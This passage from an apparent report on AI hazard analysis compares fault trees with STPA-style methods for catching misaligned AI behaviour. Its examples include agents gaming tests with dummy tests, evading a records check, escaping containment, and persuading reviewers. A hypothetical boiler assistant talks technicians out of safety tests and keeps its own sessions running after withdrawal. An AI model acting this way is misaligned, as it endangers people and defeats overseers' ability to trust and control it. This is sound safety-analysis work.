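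In *adversarial risk analysis*, the analyst deals with this by estimating what the opponent values and how likely it thinks each method is to work, predicting which method it will choose, and then calculating the risk. Ozer and colleagues place an agent's escape from containment in this tradition because the escape results from the agent's own optimisation rather than from random component failure. They describe their five-stage simulation as a simplified version with fixed probabilities, so the simulated agent cannot switch to another method when a control improves.

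The approach requires knowing a trained agent's goal and beliefs, which are both hard to learn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were worried about a check of their records, but OpenAI had not used that check. An analyst who modelled only the real safeguards would have had no reason to expect the attack.

### Parts that stop and parts that mislead

Computer scientists who design networks of machines make a related distinction between a *crash fault*, where a machine stops working, and a *Byzantine fault*, where it can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different machines. The name "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

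Byzantine faults are harder to tolerate than crashes. If machines can only crash, and the others can tell when one has crashed, two machines are enough to survive one failure. But if one machine may have a Byzantine fault and messages carry no signatures, even three machines can't guarantee agreement. Suppose machine A sends B an order to open a gate, and C tells B that A ordered it to keep the gate shut. B can't tell whether A sent conflicting orders or C misreported its order. Without signatures, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines, so tolerating one takes at least four.

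Garbled output and deliberate deception can both count as Byzantine faults, because the definition allows any behaviour. This is an advantage when nobody knows which kind of failure to expect. However, a Byzantine fault-tolerant system is guaranteed to work only if no more than *f* machines are faulty, where *f* is the number it was designed to tolerate. Four copies of one language model have the same parameters, so if one has learned a wrong goal, all four have, and adding more copies does not help.

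### When a better part makes the whole less safe

In a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates, preventing a basic event can never cause the top event. This property, called monotone structure, is usually a safe assumption for pumps and batteries. It can fail for an agent with a wrong objective, because the agent's lack of skill may be preventing the harm.

The warehouse robot with ten turns to make shows how this depends on the choice of top event. Suppose 5 per cent of robots have learned to go to the wrong bay and the rest go to the right one. Improving the accuracy of each turn from 80 to 99 per cent cuts the share of parcels that fail to reach the right bay from 90 to 14 per cent, but raises the share that reach the wrong bay from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. Better planning therefore makes the system safer if the top event is a missing parcel, but makes the top event about eight times as likely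 if it is a parcel that goes overseas by mistake.

An analyst can represent this with a *NOT gate*, which makes the harm depend on the robot having a wrong goal and *not* getting lost. The tree then no longer assumes that every improvement helps, but the analyst has to know where the gate belongs. Better detection can also make things worse. Dung and Mai warn that using representation engineering during training may teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of stopping the deception.

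### Partial failures, missing causes and gradual change

Many failures of learned systems are matters of degree. A serving bug may affect one answer in a hundred, and a model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers on some attempts but not on others. An analyst can define a threshold for each event, but the tree's 0.1 for a failed safeguard is still ambiguous. It could mean that the safeguard is completely broken in one deployment out of ten, or that the safeguard in every deployment misses one harmful command in ten. If the agent makes 20 harmful attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.1 on the first reading and, if the attempts are independent, 0.88 on the second. The difference between the readings therefore matters much more when an agent keeps trying, although a blocked attempt may also give somebody the chance to shut it down.

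A fault tree that lists every cause is harder to build for purposeful behaviour than for degraded output. Engineers can learn the common causes of degraded output from past faults, as Anthropic did with its three infrastructure bugs. But an agent pursuing a goal may search for a method that nobody has listed. The SWE-Marathon agent that replaced a test suite with 3,005 dummy tests used an unusual method that an analyst might easily have missed. In an ordinary tree, leaving out a cause can only make the estimated risk too low.

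Analysts could estimate how many routes they have missed by having two teams search for routes separately. If one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 of these, so about five are missing. But this calculation also assumes that the teams' findings are independent. If both teams rely on similar language models, they will tend to find the same routes and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

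Some harms also lack a clear starting point. ChatGPT began producing nonsense after a specific update in February 2024, but its habit of mentioning goblins grew across several models. An agent could similarly take over more and more of a company's code until nobody understood it well enough to undo the agent's changes. Each change might look harmless, and people would not lose control at any single one.

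### The case against fault trees and the replies

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered using fault trees to study AI agents that write code inside the companies that developed them, but decided against it. They argued that fault trees trace accidents to failures of individual parts and so miss hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. They also argued that fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which gradual loss of control may not have.

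They also rejected numerical estimates for loss of control, because nobody has an established way to break such an accident into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate frequencies, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature to supply the inputs.

Carlucci and colleagues' point about numbers is strong, but their objections to the diagram go a little too far. Vesely and colleagues describe a bridge that opens at the wrong moment although every part works, and their handbook includes such faults in the tree. An analyst can also include an interaction between working parts, but thinking of it is hard because the method offers little guidance on where to look. The objection about triggers applies better to event trees, because a fault tree needs only a clear definition of the unwanted outcome. For gradual loss of control, even that definition is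 hard to write. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees on general grounds and did not report trying one on their own case.

Defenders can also point to extensions of the method that deal with dependence, such as common-cause terms, conditional probabilities and the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues discuss. *Dynamic fault trees* add gates for order and timing. For example, an agent that steals a password before the company cancels it may cause harm, but a password stolen afterwards is useless. An ordinary AND gate cannot distinguish the two orders.

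| Assumption | Possible repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Common-cause terms or conditional probabilities | Estimating joint failures that nobody has seen |
| Fixed rates | Adversarial risk analysis | Learning the agent's goal and beliefs |
| Monotone structure | NOT gates | Recognising which improvements are dangerous |
| Two states | Several levels for each event | Estimating many more probabilities |
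| Completeness | A branch for other causes | Giving that branch a probability |
| A trigger | Dynamic gates and a precise top event | Deciding when gradual change becomes an accident |

With these repairs, a fault tree should handle most degraded output well, because engineers can measure how often software fails and whether one bug affects several safeguards. The repairs work less well for purposeful behaviour. A conditional probability can describe how an agent responds to the current safeguards, but the analyst has to estimate it again whenever the safeguards change. Extra gates also can't account for a route that the agent has thought of and the analyst hasn't.

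An analyst can still calculate how far the original estimate could be wrong. If every objective fault led to an agent that could defeat both checks, the probability of the top event in the deployed agent's tree would be 0.05, a hundred times the original estimate. If only one objective fault in ten did so, and the checks were independent for the rest, the total would be about 0.0055, and agents that could defeat both checks would account for 92 per cent of it. Finding out how often an objective fault leads to such an agent would therefore improve the estimate more than measuring either check's failure rate precisely.

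## Hazard analysis that starts from control rather than failed parts

A fault tree can include an accident in which every part works, but only if the analyst thinks of it first. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, helps more with finding such accidents. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines in a system give, then works out when each command would be dangerous and why a person or machine might still give it.

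The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which nothing broke. A car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, as designed, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks removed the cars.

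NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason. Its software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors on the legs detected a landing. As the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated by an amount the design allowed for, and the sensors briefly sent a touchdown signal. The software then shut down the engines, as specified, about 40 metres above the ground.

Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately only if each part behaves the same alone as it does with the others and no feedback loops or indirect interactions connect them. A company creates a feedback loop when it trains a model on its users' reactions and then uses those reactions to decide whether to release the model.

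### The four steps

1. The analyst names the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system want to prevent, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
2. The analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with what commands and what feedback.
3. For each command, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*. These are situations in which it would create a hazard to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time.
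4. The analyst writes *loss scenarios* that explain why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a sound command might fail to prevent the hazard.

A controller can be a person, a team or a program. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) divides it into a *process model*, which holds its beliefs about what it controls, and a *control algorithm*, which determines its commands from those beliefs. The lander's process model was wrong because the software had registered a landing that had not happened.

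For the fourth step, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts scenarios into four classes. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command despite correct feedback. In the second, it gives an unsafe command because the feedback is wrong. In the third, it gives the right command, but the command doesn't get through properly. In the fourth, the right command gets through, but the process doesn't respond as expected. In every class, the analyst has to consider causes with and without a failure, which is why the method can find accidents like the lander's.

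### A retrained boiler assistant

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that guides technicians through boiler repairs. The company used to pay gas engineers to grade the assistant's answers, but to save money it changes the reward so that an answer earns a point unless the technician reports a failed safety test within a day. It then retrains the assistant and tries it on 1,000 jobs. The release manager sees only the share of jobs with no reported failure. A job that nobody tested counts as a success in both the reward and the manager's figure.

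The loss is a death from carbon monoxide poisoning. The hazard is that technicians who follow the assistant's advice leave boilers running in an unsafe state. The worst-case condition is a home with no alarm.

The second step produces four control loops.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | The model | Set the reward, retrain | Reward earned in training |
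| Release manager | The assistant in service | Approve, delay, withdraw | Share of trial jobs with no reported failure |
| Assistant | The technician's work | Advice | The technician's messages |
| Technician | The boiler | Repair, test | Test result |

In the third step, the analyst considers the manager's command to approve the release. It would be unsafe to withhold approval from an update that corrects dangerous advice, or to approve a release before the trial results arrive. Approval is a single act, so it can't last too long or end too soon, but the trial can end before slow leaks appear. The most important unsafe control action here is approving the retrained assistant when its advice leaves boilers unsafe.

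The fourth step depends on how the faulty reward has changed the assistant. In the first version, its output has degraded. The new reward scores good and bad answers almost the same, and the advice has become erratic. One answer leaves out a step, and the next mixes up two boilers. Muddled instructions take longer to follow, so technicians run out of time and skip the safety test. In the second version, the assistant has learned to prevent reports of failure. It tells one technician that the test is unnecessary for this boiler model, and another that it can wait until the next visit.

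In this invented trial, the share of unsafe boilers rises from 5 to 10 per cent in both versions. We assume that untested boilers are unsafe as often as tested ones and that the tests are accurate.

| | Old assistant | Degraded output | Purposeful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs tested | 900 | 600 | 200 |
| Failures reported | 45 | 60 | 20 |
| Manager's figure | 95.5% | 94% | 98% |
| Unsafe boilers that nobody found | 5 | 40 | 80 |

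Erratic advice makes the manager's figure slightly worse, which might prompt the manager to ask why, but purposeful behaviour improves it. A manager who relied on the figure would therefore be most confident in the most dangerous assistant. OpenAI was in a similar position when it judged the sycophantic GPT‑4o partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped train it.

The analyst can now write a scenario in each class for both versions. The last two classes concern the manager's later order to withdraw the assistant.

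| Class | Degraded output | Purposeful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct feedback, unsafe command | The manager hears about muddled advice but expects technicians to get used to it | The manager hears that technicians skip tests and blames the technicians |
| Wrong feedback, unsafe command | Confused technicians run out of time to test | The assistant talks technicians out of testing |
| Right command, not carried out properly | Some servers keep running the retrained version | The assistant has to end its own open sessions, and it carries on |
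| Command carried out, hazard remains | Boilers repaired on bad advice are still running | Technicians keep the shortcuts they learned from the assistant |

### When a repair to the feedback stops working

The company could make the safety test compulsory, so that technicians can't close a job without it. With the old assistant, technicians would have reported 50 failures under this rule, and the manager would have seen a figure of 95 per cent. With the erratic assistant, they report 100 failures, so the figure falls to 90 per cent and the manager has a clear reason to refuse the release.

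The rule may not work against the other assistant. If its goal is to prevent reports of failure, it could tell technicians to test boilers before they warm up. If half of the unsafe boilers pass when cold, technicians report 50 failures and the manager sees 95 per cent, the same as with the old assistant.

To anticipate this, the analyst must repeat the third and fourth steps with the assistant as the controller. One of its unsafe control actions is advising a technician to skip the test when nobody has shown that the boiler is safe. Thomas lists reasons a controller might act unsafely despite correct information, including its control algorithm and its *responsibilities*, which include the end states it tries to reach. Engineers may set these responsibilities in the design, but a controller may also develop its own. A learned goal is one of these responsibilities. If the advice is erratic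 and just happens to leave out the test, the cause is the control algorithm instead, and the advice is unlikely to adapt when the company changes the rules.

### A safety argument for a research agent

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the four steps to a *safety case* that Korbak and colleagues had sketched earlier that year. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerned an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it and might try to leak the company's code.

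Mylius chose one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, then explored four unsafe control actions in detail. The analysis made several kinds of cause explicit:

- *Human*: the agent might persuade a reviewer that suspicious work is harmless.
- *Organisational*: security staff might lack the authority to insist on a shutdown.
- *Operational*: pressure to finish research might conflict with security rules.
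- *Technical*: a bug might stop a safeguard from working.
- *Feedback*: nobody might check that a command had taken effect.

The bug and the missing check could cause trouble with any kind of agent, but persuading the reviewer matters mainly if the agent has a goal that the reviewer would obstruct. Mylius points out that the persuasion scenario has both a human cause and a technical one, which is a channel through which the agent can reach the reviewer.

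Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that Mylius found more causes. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The exercise is good evidence that a structured search can find causes an informal one misses, but it does not compare STPA with fault trees.

### Wrong beliefs about a model's goal

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a general table of causes for analysts to consult in the fourth step. The paper covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system.

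Several of their scenarios begin with an error in the controller's process model. In one, people think training has optimised the AI for X, but the reward function rewards X′, and the tests don't distinguish the two. For the boiler assistant, X is safe boilers and X′ is an absence of reported failures. In another, the model has learned a different goal from the one people think it has, and evaluations before deployment don't reveal this. In a third, the AI is too weak for its job because people overestimated its abilities. An analyst who notes only that "the manager misunderstood the model" would therefore miss whether the model had the wrong goal or lacked a skill.

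They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, somebody adds a keyword and the agent starts flagging far too many messages. In another, the agent has acquired a goal of its own, ignores threats from one group and misleads the people who check its work. In a third, the agent ignores an instruction because obeying it would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, and its controllers make the system more dangerous by forcing the instruction through.

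The study covers only the period when a system is operating. An analyst can use the table to record that the reward was wrong. To work out who changed the reward and what they knew, the analyst needs a separate control loop for training. Barrett and colleagues also left out systems in which an AI is the controller and did not compare their framework with other methods.

### A coding agent and a late shutdown

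Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They focused on the fourth of their eight hazards, H-4, in which a company's safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of its deployed model. In one unsafe control action under this hazard, the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.

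They give two scenarios for it. In the first, the team recognises the danger but its decision procedure takes too long. In the second, the warning is delayed or lost on its way to the team. In both, everyone may do what the rules require. Neither scenario depends on why the output was harmful, so a faster procedure would help with both an erratic agent and a purposeful one.

Other entries in the analysis are closer to the boiler example. In hazard H-7, the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, monitoring tools or training data. In some scenarios, the feedback is accurate but measures the wrong quantity, such as the share of jobs with no reported failure, and this could hide either version of the boiler assistant's fault. In others, the feedback is false or fabricated, which is more worrying if the agent itself is the source.

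A language model generated about 250 scenarios for the study, and a second instance of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the results but warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers. Because language models' errors overlap, this is a serious concern if the model under analysis resembles the one writing the scenarios.

### Gaps in published rules and gradual drift

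Carlucci and colleagues counted about 50 gaps using a different method, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA). An analyst checks a description of how a system should run to see whether every control loop has a controller, a command and feedback. No AI company publishes such a description, so the team assembled one from safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and laws.

Not all of the 50 items are missing controls. Some are doubts about whether a control is adequate, for example whether people can review code as fast as agents write it. The clearest gaps are four tasks with no named person or team:

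- maintaining the rules on what a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned these tasks without saying so publicly. They also report that the documents name somebody who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it, although their own table lists a safety officer who can restrict the scope of deployment. So the gap seems narrower than they suggest, and seems to concern who can act quickly once a model is in use.

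Their third method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), deals with accidents that grow out of ordinary variation in people's work. They found four patterns:

- Staff relax several safeguards at once, each for a sensible reason, because they are all under pressure to work faster.
- A new model replaces an old one overnight, while the safeguards remain set for the old one.
- Code written by the agent accumulates until the tests reflect the agent's own mistakes.
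- Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and check the code against that rather than independently.

The third pattern is also a case of distorted feedback, and a systematic error is enough to produce it. FRAM relies on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deliberately adapted to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption. FRAM is therefore better suited to degraded output and gradual drift than to purposeful behaviour. It also requires observations of real work, which Carlucci and colleagues did not have.

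### Comparison with fault trees

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation against fault trees and other traditional methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Some evaluations involved a real accident that the analysts had not been told about, and in some of these only STPA found the accident's cause.

This kind of blind test is the right one, because it's easy to find a cause after an accident. But the claim comes from the people who teach the method, and the handbook gives no figures for individual evaluations. Mars Polar Lander is a more specific example. According to Thomas, its software had no rule against cutting the engines without an active sign of landing, and a safety assessment based on fault trees and similar methods missed this. That doesn't establish that an STPA team would have caught the problem before the crash.

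Fault trees and STPA differ more in how much they help the analyst think of a badly timed command than in whether they can include one. Vesely and colleagues' fault trees, for example, allow for a bridge that opens on such a command. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, therefore divide the methods too sharply when they assign fault trees only to scenarios that are both unreliable and unsafe, and STPA to those as well as scenarios that are unsafe but reliable.

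To compare fault trees and STPA directly on AI, organisers would give two groups of analysts the same description of a company about to retrain a model, including a fault in the reward that neither group is told about. One group would use fault trees and the other STPA. The organisers would then count how many teams in each group found the fault and how many foresaw that the model might work around a repair.

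### What the analyst still has to decide

STPA does not produce probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards or scenarios. A company with limited time still has to choose which scenario to address first. It could put the most plausible scenarios into a fault tree as basic events and measure how often they occur. For the boiler assistant, one such event would be "the technician skips the test", and the company could estimate how often this happens by visiting a random sample of homes.

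Different analysts will also draw different structures. Mylius listed 14 entities and 18 hazards for an AI agent working inside its developer. Carlucci and colleagues listed three controllers, one codebase and eight hazards for a similar situation. They regard such differences as normal for a method that relies on judgement, and argue that writing the judgements down lets others check them. This is reasonable, but two careful teams may still miss different hazards, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding them all.

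The most important choice is whether to draw the model as a controlled process or as a controller with its own aims. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI can be both. An analyst who draws the boiler assistant only as something the company controls will probably recommend compulsory tests and stop there. Always giving the model its own aims, however, means spending a lot of time on scenarios that never arise if its output is merely erratic. The company could gather evidence by running a trial in which the safety test is compulsory for a random half of the technicians, and checking whether that half start testing boilers cold.
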